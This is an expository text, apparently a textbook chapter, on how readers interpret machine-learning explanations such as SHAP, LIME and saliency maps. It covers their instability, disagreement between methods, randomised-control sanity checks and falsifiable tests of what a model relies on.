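Sensemaking theory is one account of why readers complete the same explanation differently. The organisational theorist Karl Weick developed it to describe how people understand surprising events, and *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies it to explanations of machine learning. According to the theory, people pick out a few cues, build a story around them and stop once the story is plausible enough to act on. Readers who notice different cues will understand the model differently, and those with a plausible story will have little reason to look for a more accurate one. *Sensible AI* proposes these effects but doesn't test them.

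One participant in the 2020 survey saw a chart that seemed to link high income with college education, private-sector work, marriage and being white, and concluded that it "makes actual sense". The researchers had moved the feature names around, so the participant had made sense of a chart that misrepresented the model. In the *Titanic* study, one novice suggested that passengers with expensive tickets had access to more lifeboats, and another that older passengers had failed to reach the boats. Either may be true, but the SHAP values contained no information about lifeboats. These quotations show that people invent stories to make sense of an explanation, but not how often.

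Readers may also project their own expectations onto the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether anything besides colour affected how important readers thought a shaded word was to a model. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. Workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so the ratings couldn't be right or wrong about any model.

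Colour had by far the largest effect, but workers also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than their colours alone would predict. Schuff and colleagues suggest that workers partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to *them* in judging the review.

Workers' comments show two ways of handling a highlight that makes no sense. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Another thought the highlighted word "it" was meaningless but rated it 7, reasoning that the AI must be judging the word by itself. The first worker trusted common sense over the colour, while the second trusted the colour. Given the same heatmap, they could easily have disagreed about whether the model was using evidence or noise.

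The effect of emotional words didn't appear in a later experiment that used Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Perhaps a real model already gives high scores to emotional words, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the reader's opinion from the effect of the colour, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The evidence that readers project their own views onto highlighted words therefore consists of one experiment and some comments.

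Display effects have firmer support. The length of a word affected its rating in all three studies by Schuff and colleagues: the first English study, one that used German sentences with 25 participants, and one that used the Integrated Gradients scores with 60. In the first English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The initial rise probably occurs because a longer word has a larger coloured box. If "she" and "doubled" had identical scores in the sentence about Dr Lee, readers would tend to think that "doubled" mattered more.

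Ratings also depended on what else a worker had seen. In two of the three studies, workers gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose as they progressed through the sentences. Two auditors who read the same heatmaps in different orders might therefore judge the same word differently. However, a bias that affects all readers in the same way leads them to the same mistake. In the first two studies, each person saw a different set of random colours, so the researchers couldn't measure whether people disagreed over the same heatmap.

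### When readers agree

Readers sometimes agree almost completely. The best-known case comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the 2016 paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to classify an animal as a wolf if there was snow in the picture.

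They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with the image regions LIME highlighted.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
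|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Several things made agreement easy. The highlighted region had an obvious name and was away from the animal, so students didn't have to choose between fur, ears and the outline of the head. Most importantly, the two mistakes were contrast cases. If the classifier recognised wolves by their faces, snow shouldn't have made it label a husky as a wolf, and the students could see that it had. Twelve of them had worked this out before seeing any explanation. The experiment shows that explanations can help readers agree when the examples already rule out the main rival interpretations, but it doesn't show whether readers would have agreed if given a single heatmap and a correct prediction.

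The scoring also made agreement more likely, because the evaluators counted any answer that mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent. The researchers described the classifier as responding to snow or to a light background at the bottom of the picture. A student who thought it had learned to recognise snow and one who thought it responded to pale pixels would both have been marked correct, but they would disagree about how it would label a husky on white sand.

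The three experts who examined Gemma's features similarly disagreed about individual features, but all found that incoherent examples were the most common failure. A broad conclusion leaves fewer ways to disagree, and for some purposes it is enough. For example, knowing that the wolf classifier depends on the background is a good reason not to deploy it, even without knowing which aspect of the background matters.

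### Useful explanations that nobody checks

People who use these methods at work rarely have a fault planted by researchers to check an explanation against. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common kind, used by 70.6% of them. The same share worked in universities, so the sample represents researchers better than it does people at banks or hospitals.

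Of the 34 respondents, 26 (76.5%) said the methods had helped at least moderately with their goals. But 15 (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. So at least seven people found the methods helpful but didn't know how to check the quality of the explanations.

Respondents could name several ways they had judged whether explanations were correct. The most common was comparison with expert knowledge (44.1%), while 35.3% used a quantitative measure and 11.8% ran a user study. Some respondents (14.7%) had not evaluated correctness but expected the explanations to be right because they matched what the respondents already believed. Two readers with different expectations who did this would continue to disagree, because each would accept the explanations that fit their own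 view.

The survey is evidence of how people judge explanations, but it doesn't measure how often they interpret the same one differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part. They report separately on nine people who used only interpretable models. All nine found these models at least moderately helpful, but three also said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

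## Checking that the pattern is not an artefact

Four checks can show that a pattern in an explanation is an artefact of random sampling, the choice of method, an accident of training or the design of the network. The table lists the checks in the order it makes sense to run them.

| Check | What changes | Conclusion that a failure blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | The random sample that the method draws | "This feature mattered most", or any other claim about the order of the scores |
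| Change the method | The formula behind the scores | "This feature is important", unless the claim names the measure |
| Retrain the model | The model, while the task stays the same | Claims about the data, or about accurate models in general |
| Compare with a control | Whether the model has learned anything relevant | "This pattern shows what the model learned" |

A failed check makes only some conclusions unwarranted. If the bank retrains its model and the scores change, we can't conclude that every accurate model would weigh missed payments the same way. But the original scores still describe the model that refused the applicant.

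### Repeating the run

SHAP software usually fills in absent features from a random sample of training records, so a second run can return different scores for the same applicant and the same model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where one method gives several valid but substantially different explanations of one prediction. They trained five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets. Keeping the model and the case fixed, they ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 training records, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They used three measures:

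- The distance between two sets of scores, √Σᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ′)², shows how far the numbers moved.
- The Jaccard distance between two top threes is 1 minus the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. It is 0 if the lists contain the same features and 0.5 if one feature differs.
- Rank-biased overlap compares the full rankings and gives more weight to the top positions.

The table shows results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Its top three changed more often than those of the other models.

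| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes (diagnosis) | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (earnings over $50,000) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not given |
| Give Me Some Credit (late repayment) | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

To judge whether such changes are large, Hwang and colleagues compared them with two null models, which are random processes that show how much variation to expect under stated assumptions. For the size of the scores, they imagined two explanations that each divide a total of 0.4 among the features at random, with a larger share for a few leading features. For the rankings, they imagined two random variations on a common ranking, where the probability of a variation falls with every pair of features it puts in the wrong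 order:

P(ranking) ∝ q^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

They tried q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They counted a pair of runs as unstable on a measure if the difference exceeded the null model's lowest value.

Almost no pairs were unstable when judged by the size of the scores, but the threshold for this measure is very lenient. With 16 features, their formula puts it at about 0.13. For one applicant in the German Credit data, the six features that ever reached the top three had median scores between 0.004 and 0.055. Setting all six to zero would move the explanation by only 0.10, so it would still count as stable. The threshold for the top three is so strict that a change in even one feature exceeds it, so the null model has no effect. The percentages in the table are therefore just how often the top three changed, which is still the more useful result for someone who reads only the top of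 a chart.

The model gave that applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run the leading features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

| Feature | Median score | Range of ranks | Runs in top three (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 |
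| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 |

Naming any of these as the main reason in a refusal letter would not be honest. Citing savings as a contributing factor would still be justified, because their score stayed between 0.028 and 0.065 in all five runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features each reached the top three in at least four runs.

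A larger sample often helps. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% to 19% when the sample grew from 100 records to 1,600. On German Credit, for the two neural networks and three of the four ways of choosing records, 9–13% of pairs still differed even with the whole training set. The software was still sampling combinations of features, trying at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible.

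Another way to get stable scores is to replace the random sample with a fixed summary of the data. Using k-means clustering to build 100 typical records gave nearly the same explanation in every run. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. The summary is a different baseline, so its scores measure something slightly different.

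Some methods involve no randomness and return identical scores on every run. They always pass a rerun check, so passing it is not evidence that the pattern is real, and the analyst should vary the baseline records instead.

### Changing the method

Data scientists often run a second explanation method on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. They looked for other kinds of mismatch, which the researchers turned into measures of disagreement.

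| Mismatch | Interviewees who counted it as disagreement (of 25) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 | Share of the top k features that both lists contain |
| Different signs | 19 | Share that both lists contain with the same sign |
| Different order at the top | 18 | Share that both lists contain in the same position |
| Different order among features of interest | 16 | Rank correlation, or share of pairs in the same order |

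A fifth measure, signed rank agreement, requires both the sign and the position to match. Two measures compare the order among features of interest, which makes six in all.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on loan applicants, criminal defendants, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for each method's scores to settle, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk levels, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

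On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The two groups disagreed strongly with each other. A linear model shows why. Suppose the output is 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. The gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, which ranks x₁ first, while gradient × input gives 0.3 and 0.5, which ranks x₂ first.

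| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 | x₁ |
| SmoothGrad | 0.3 | 0.1 | x₁ |
| Gradient × input | 0.3 | 0.5 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | 0.3 | 0.5 | x₂ |

All four are correct. A small change in x₁ affects the output more than an equal change in x₂, but x₂ contributes more to the total. Because of this disagreement, we can't call x₁ "the most important feature", but we can still say that the output is most sensitive to it. If two programs estimate the *same* quantity with the same baseline and still disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate.

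To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of charts to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. In 68% of responses, participants thought the charts mostly or completely disagreed. None of the main reasons they gave for choosing a chart involved testing the model: 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% were that the chart matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

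The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, those who said they had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common each habit is, but their answers show that some practitioners choose the explanation they prefer.

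### Retraining the model

Two models can be equally accurate and make the same predictions for different reasons. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) used Shapley values on three risk assessment datasets and found that models with very similar overall performance could produce inconsistent and even contradictory explanations for the same person. Disagreement among the models' predictions was not a reliable sign of disagreement among their explanations. An analyst therefore can't skip this check just because the retrained models predict the same outcomes.

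*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. A hypothesis class is the family of functions that a training algorithm can choose from, such as linear functions or combinations of decision trees. Thackshanaramana B trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept the test cases to which all five gave the same label, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

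In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For 200 people whose income was classified the same way by the logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree-based model, the highest scores were usually for marital status, relationship and occupation in XGBoost, and for education, sex and age in the logistic regression.

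A smaller comparison added neural networks and a second linear model.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The models differ partly because tree-based models can learn interactions between features, while linear models and GAMs can only add up each feature's separate contribution. Thackshanaramana B argues that more data would not remove this difference.

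The study's strongest claim is that the hypothesis class causes the disagreement, rather than chance differences in training. This claim relies on a control experiment that used identical training and test data on 20 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation. This suggests that the two XGBoost models were identical. By default, XGBoost uses every record and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed normally changes nothing. If the models were identical, the control could not measure the effect of chance in training.

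The main comparison also used one SHAP algorithm for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression, so some of the difference may come from the algorithms. When the study used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximation making all models look more alike, but acknowledges that the result may be partly specific to SHAP. The study also counted two models as making the same prediction if their labels matched, even if one gave a borrower a 51% risk of default and the other 99%.

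The paper's other caveats are that it covers only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data and that its account doesn't fit the disagreement among neural networks well. Even so, the finding that cases with the same label often get different explanations seems secure, because it agrees with Brunet and colleagues' result. The evidence that hypothesis class is the main cause of these differences is weaker.

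If the pattern fails this check, we can't conclude from "this model relies on marital status" that "marital status is what separates high earners from low earners". The explanation may also no longer hold after the model is next updated. Both retraining and repeating the run are needed, because neither can substitute for the other. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, retraining usually changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, while a new sample of baseline records changed them more on the two large ones.

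### Comparing with a control that has nothing to explain

The first three checks all use models that have learned the task. If a method highlights object outlines regardless of what the model has learned, its maps could pass all three. To detect this, an analyst needs a control model that has learned nothing relevant.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two such controls for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could memorise the answers but not learn what the images in each class had in common. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation's sharp, attractive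 maps changed very little when the upper layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures.

Later papers disputed what this shows about the methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of tasks had distorted the results. For instance, a picture of a handwritten digit contains little besides the ink for any network to respond to, so accurate maps of two very different networks might look alike. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) objected that maps that are mostly noise can pass easily, because noise changes whenever the network does. They also argued that when only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the lower layers still tend to reach the output, so even a good map should change only in part.

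These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how well they do on the check, but they matter less to someone interpreting a single map. If a random network produces much the same map, the map is not evidence of what the network learned, whether the similarity comes from the method or the task. Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison into a statistical test. The dead salmon in the brain-scanning study behind its title seemed to respond because researchers tested a great many points in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper applies the name "dead salmon" to any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that is known to contain none. Its test has four steps:

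1. Choose a number T that measures the strength of the pattern.
2. Calculate T for the trained model.
3. Build B control models and apply the same method to each of them.
4. Count the controls whose T is at least as large as the trained model's, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such controls) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the trained model as one more member of the group, so the p-value cannot be zero. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

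The choice of control determines what the test can show. Comparing the model with one that has random parameters tests whether the pattern requires any training. Comparing it with one trained on shuffled labels tests whether the pattern requires the real relationship between inputs and labels. Randomising a single block of the network tests whether the pattern depends on what that block learned.

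The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. Researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, a language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT also did well, and their results were not statistically distinguishable from the trained model's at any layer. A likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn that the response to "terrible" goes with negative reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random copies.

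The result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. It blocks the claim that the probe's accuracy is evidence of something BERT learned.

### What a p-value of 0.04 establishes

Suppose that a husky classifier's saliency maps place 60% of their total score on the dog's head, averaged over a set of photographs. An analyst applies the same method to 99 networks with the same design and random parameters, and three of them place at least 60% there. Then

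p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04

If training made no difference to this measure, the trained network would rank in the top four of the 100 networks only 4% of the time. Its rank is therefore moderate evidence that training increased the concentration on the head.

The result doesn't mean there is a 96% probability that the network recognises heads. It also doesn't show that the effect is large, since the random networks might place 55% on the head on average. The analyst should report that average alongside the p-value.

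The test also can't distinguish between the fur and ear readings from earlier, because both predict the same concentration on the head. The pattern may not even be linked to huskies, since a network trained to recognise cats might also concentrate on the heads of dogs. Comparing the classifier with random networks can't rule this out.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the analyst chose the head before looking at the maps. An analyst who tests ten unrelated regions at this threshold has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34) of finding at least one "significant" region even if training affected none of them. The simplest correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the analyst would need at least 199 controls.

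### When agreement between methods is evidence

People often trust a pattern more when several methods find it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two methods highlights 80% of the features that matter and 10% of those that don't. An analyst who thinks a feature is equally likely to matter or not then sees it highlighted.

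| Evidence | Odds that the feature matters |
|---|---|
| One method highlights it | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 to 1 |
| Both highlight it, with independent mistakes | 0.64 / 0.01 = 64 to 1 |
| Both highlight it, with mostly shared mistakes | 0.64 / 0.08 = 8 to 1 |

In the last row, a flaw common to both methods makes them highlight the same 8% of irrelevant features, and each method highlights only about 2% more on its own. The second method therefore adds almost nothing to the first.

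A shared baseline can be such a flaw, since two methods that start from a black image will both ignore black pixels. Methods can also agree because they share a formula. In the linear example above, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input must agree, so their agreement is not independent evidence. In the photographs Krishna and colleagues studied, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but both methods scored the same predefined regions of each image. If a region combined a dog's head with a patch of snow, neither method could separate their effects on the model's output.

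The same reasoning applies to models. Thackshanaramana B proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that agree on the label. When a case scored above 0.7 across four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. That makes the score useful for spotting unstable cases. But four of the five models were built from decision trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models, and the thresholds came from the same data as the results.

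Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they use different baselines and measure importance differently. Even then, it supports only what the methods have in common. In the earlier example, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both returned (1, 1) for the sum and for the product, so nobody could tell from their agreement which of the two the model was computing.

### How free choice allows selective reporting

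If explanations vary, whoever produces them can choose which one other people see. For the German Credit applicant, savings ranked in the top three in three of five runs. A lender who didn't want to mention savings could run SHAP three times and pick a chart, without altering the model or falsifying any numbers. If savings' true rate of reaching the top three is 60%, the lender would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting at least one chart that leaves savings out of the top three.

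Changing the method or the baseline produces more charts to choose from. Six methods, each run five times with each of three baselines, would produce up to 90. A company can also choose between equally accurate models. In the income example, sex was among the leading features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so a company could pick the model with the less awkward explanation, although neither chart is enough to establish whether its model discriminates.

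An analyst can choose explanations selectively without bad intentions. A third of the reasons people gave Krishna and colleagues for preferring one chart were that it matched their intuition. An analyst who always chooses this way will keep the explanations that make the model look sensible and discard those that might have revealed a fault. A radiologist who sees a hospital's name highlighted on a scan might switch methods, get a map that highlights the tumour, and think the problem is solved, even though the model still uses the name.

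The simplest protection is to choose the method, the baseline, the number of runs and the measure of the pattern before seeing any results, and to keep every output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychologists adopted a similar practice, preregistration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. The paper concedes that its framework can't stop researchers from choosing an analysis that favours a particular explanation, but it asks them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

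## Testing rival readings against the model

A pattern that passes the four checks usually still fits several readings, and a chart of scores doesn't show which input would tell them apart. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that feature scores alone aren't a hypothesis about the model. A person has to propose one, and the scores can then be part of the evidence for it.

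### Turning a reading into a prediction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write each reading as a prediction about the model's output for a specified kind of input.
2. Find inputs for which the predictions differ. An input on which the readings agree, like the fish sentence in the restaurant example, can't help.
3. Change the input, altering only what the readings disagree about.
4. Before running the model, decide how many inputs to try, how large a change in the output counts, and which results would count against each reading.

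For the sum, the product and the maximum, which had equal scores, a single query at (1, 0) is enough. People rarely draw such exact predictions from a heatmap, and they often word their readings so loosely that no output could contradict them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) give an example from a paper about a program that plays Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. A saliency map highlighted a diver, and the paper claimed that the program had "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

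One way to test the claim is to compare it with a simpler explanation, that the program fires constantly, whatever is in front of it. If the program fires because it treats the diver as an enemy, it should stop when someone removes the diver, but if it fires constantly, it should continue.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in three parts: what the map highlights, what the program has learned, and what it does as a result. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A claim about a Breakout program might be that the map highlights the bricks, that the program has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel through them, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. The last part is the easiest to test, because it only requires counting how often the ball goes to the tunnel.

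### Changing an input without making it unnatural

The obvious way to test whether a feature matters is to remove it. Saliency methods do this by greying out part of an image, blurring it, or painting over an object in the background colour. A photograph with a grey square over the dog's head is unlike anything in the network's training data, so if the husky score falls, the cause could be either the missing head or the unfamiliar square.

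Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to a game's screen.

| Kind of change | Does the state of the game change? | Does the concept being tested change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

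In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention alters more than the tester intended. Most saliency methods distort the image, which can have this effect. A semantics-preserving change is usually a better test, because the game renders the new screen by its own rules and the concept stays intact.

The equivalent for other data is a natural substitution, which replaces a feature with something that could have been there. A tester can swap a word for another of the same kind, or use a photograph of a husky with its ears folded back. Even if these inputs look ordinary to a person, they may be unfamiliar to the model, as with "Oaxacan" in the restaurant example.

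Another option is to remove the feature from the training data and train a new model, so that the model is not tested on inputs with a feature unexpectedly missing. But this shows whether a new model can do without the feature, not whether the original model relied on it. Suppose the original model relies entirely on one feature, and a second feature always has the same value as the first. A model retrained without the first feature will use the second and lose no accuracy, so someone could wrongly conclude that the original model didn't need the first.

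*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes a similar distinction for neurons, the individual units of a network. Switching off a neuron in a trained network shows only how that network performs without something it had throughout training. To find out whether image networks *need* neurons that respond mainly to particular classes, Leavitt and Morcos had earlier trained networks with a penalty on such neurons. The networks performed well without them, and sometimes better. Substitution can test whether a particular model uses something, but testing whether the task requires it takes retraining.

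### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In their Atari games, a network receives the screen image and chooses the next move. Researchers often use saliency maps to explain these moves.

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited work introducing four types of saliency map, to find out how often researchers test such explanations. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims. They treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus in all 46 and also explained what the agent was doing in 40, but gave further experimental evidence for only three.

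In the first of these, maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers added a pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. In the second, a Space Invaders agent always attacked from the left. When the researchers turned the enemy formation upside down, it still attacked from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third, visualisations suggested that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. The results were consistent with all three claims. The other 43 may also be true, but the only evidence given for them was the maps.

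Atrey and colleagues wrote three hypotheses of their own rather than retesting the published claims. They watched agents play Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies, and based the hypotheses on popular or striking patterns in the maps. They made the maps with three methods and used ToyBox, a version of the games that lets researchers change the state of play.

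| Reading of the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels | Shift or mirror the bricks, sometimes with the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on its position |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | The agent's reward changed, but the map hardly did |
| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency had almost no relation to distance |

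None of the three maps was good evidence for its reading. In Breakout, an agent that recognised tunnels in general should have produced similar maps wherever the tunnel was. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still didn't follow the tunnel.

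This result is weaker evidence about the agent's behaviour because Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not how often the agent sent the ball towards it. The agent might aim at every tunnel even if the map highlights only some. Recording where the ball went after each change would have tested the reading directly.

They did measure behaviour in the score experiment. All four changes to the displayed score affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, and some did more damage than others. So the agent's play depends on the score display. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in a normal game, so nobody could have used the saliency map to predict which change would do the most damage.

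For saliency maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of them as statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent, but consecutive moments in a game depend on each other. The safest conclusion is that the correlations were weak.

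The score experiment also shows that unnatural inputs can be hard to avoid. The altered screens contained ordinary digits, but a half-finished board with a score of zero never occurs in normal play. The agent may have been using the score to guide its route, or the odd combination may have disrupted its play. One of the surveyed papers, on Breakout, suggested training an agent that never sees the score. In Amidar, this would show whether an agent needs the score to play well, but not how the existing agent uses it.

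The enemy experiment is the best argument for intervening instead of just watching. In saliency maps made by blurring part of the screen, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close to the player, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. Someone who only watched the game would have found some support for the reading. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction.

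Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "exploratory" and not explanatory, meaning that a map can suggest what to test but can't reliably establish why an agent acts as it does. In the score experiment, the maps highlighted the score display, which few people would otherwise have thought to change, but the researchers had to change it to find out that it affected play. The study covers one type of agent in two games, and the researchers picked the hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong.

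### Claims that a test could contradict

Leavitt and Morcos argue more broadly that interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, relies too much on intuition. An attractive picture can make people feel they understand a network even if it misrepresents the network. They recommend comparing pictures with a baseline (such as the randomised controls described earlier), measuring effects instead of judging them by eye, and testing whether explanations help people. Above all, they recommend stating hypotheses that a result could contradict. As an example, they rewrite a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond to one feature such as curves, until it makes a precise prediction.

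| Strength | Claim | What has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing; no result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | It could be false, but such neurons might exist without affecting anything |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should reduce accuracy | It names an intervention and a result |
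| Strong | Switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage | It also states what a rival predicts |

Finding that a neuron tracks something doesn't show that the model relies on it. Researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When another group switched it off, the model detected sentiment almost as well as before. The model therefore didn't depend on the neuron, though the neuron might still have contributed, since other neurons may have carried the same information.

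Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that interpretation could become a way to evaluate models. A good interpretation could reveal that a model reaches correct answers for bad reasons, whereas a benchmark records only whether the answers are correct. They argue that this requires claims about a model to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Reproducible claims hold up across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive claims specify what the model will do under new conditions.

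A hypothetical model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men, in which case the model merely expresses a gender already given in the sentence. The training data can't distinguish between these readings, but testing the model on two further sentences could.

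| Sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If the neuron responds to men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished her shift | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse finished his shift | Inactive | Active |

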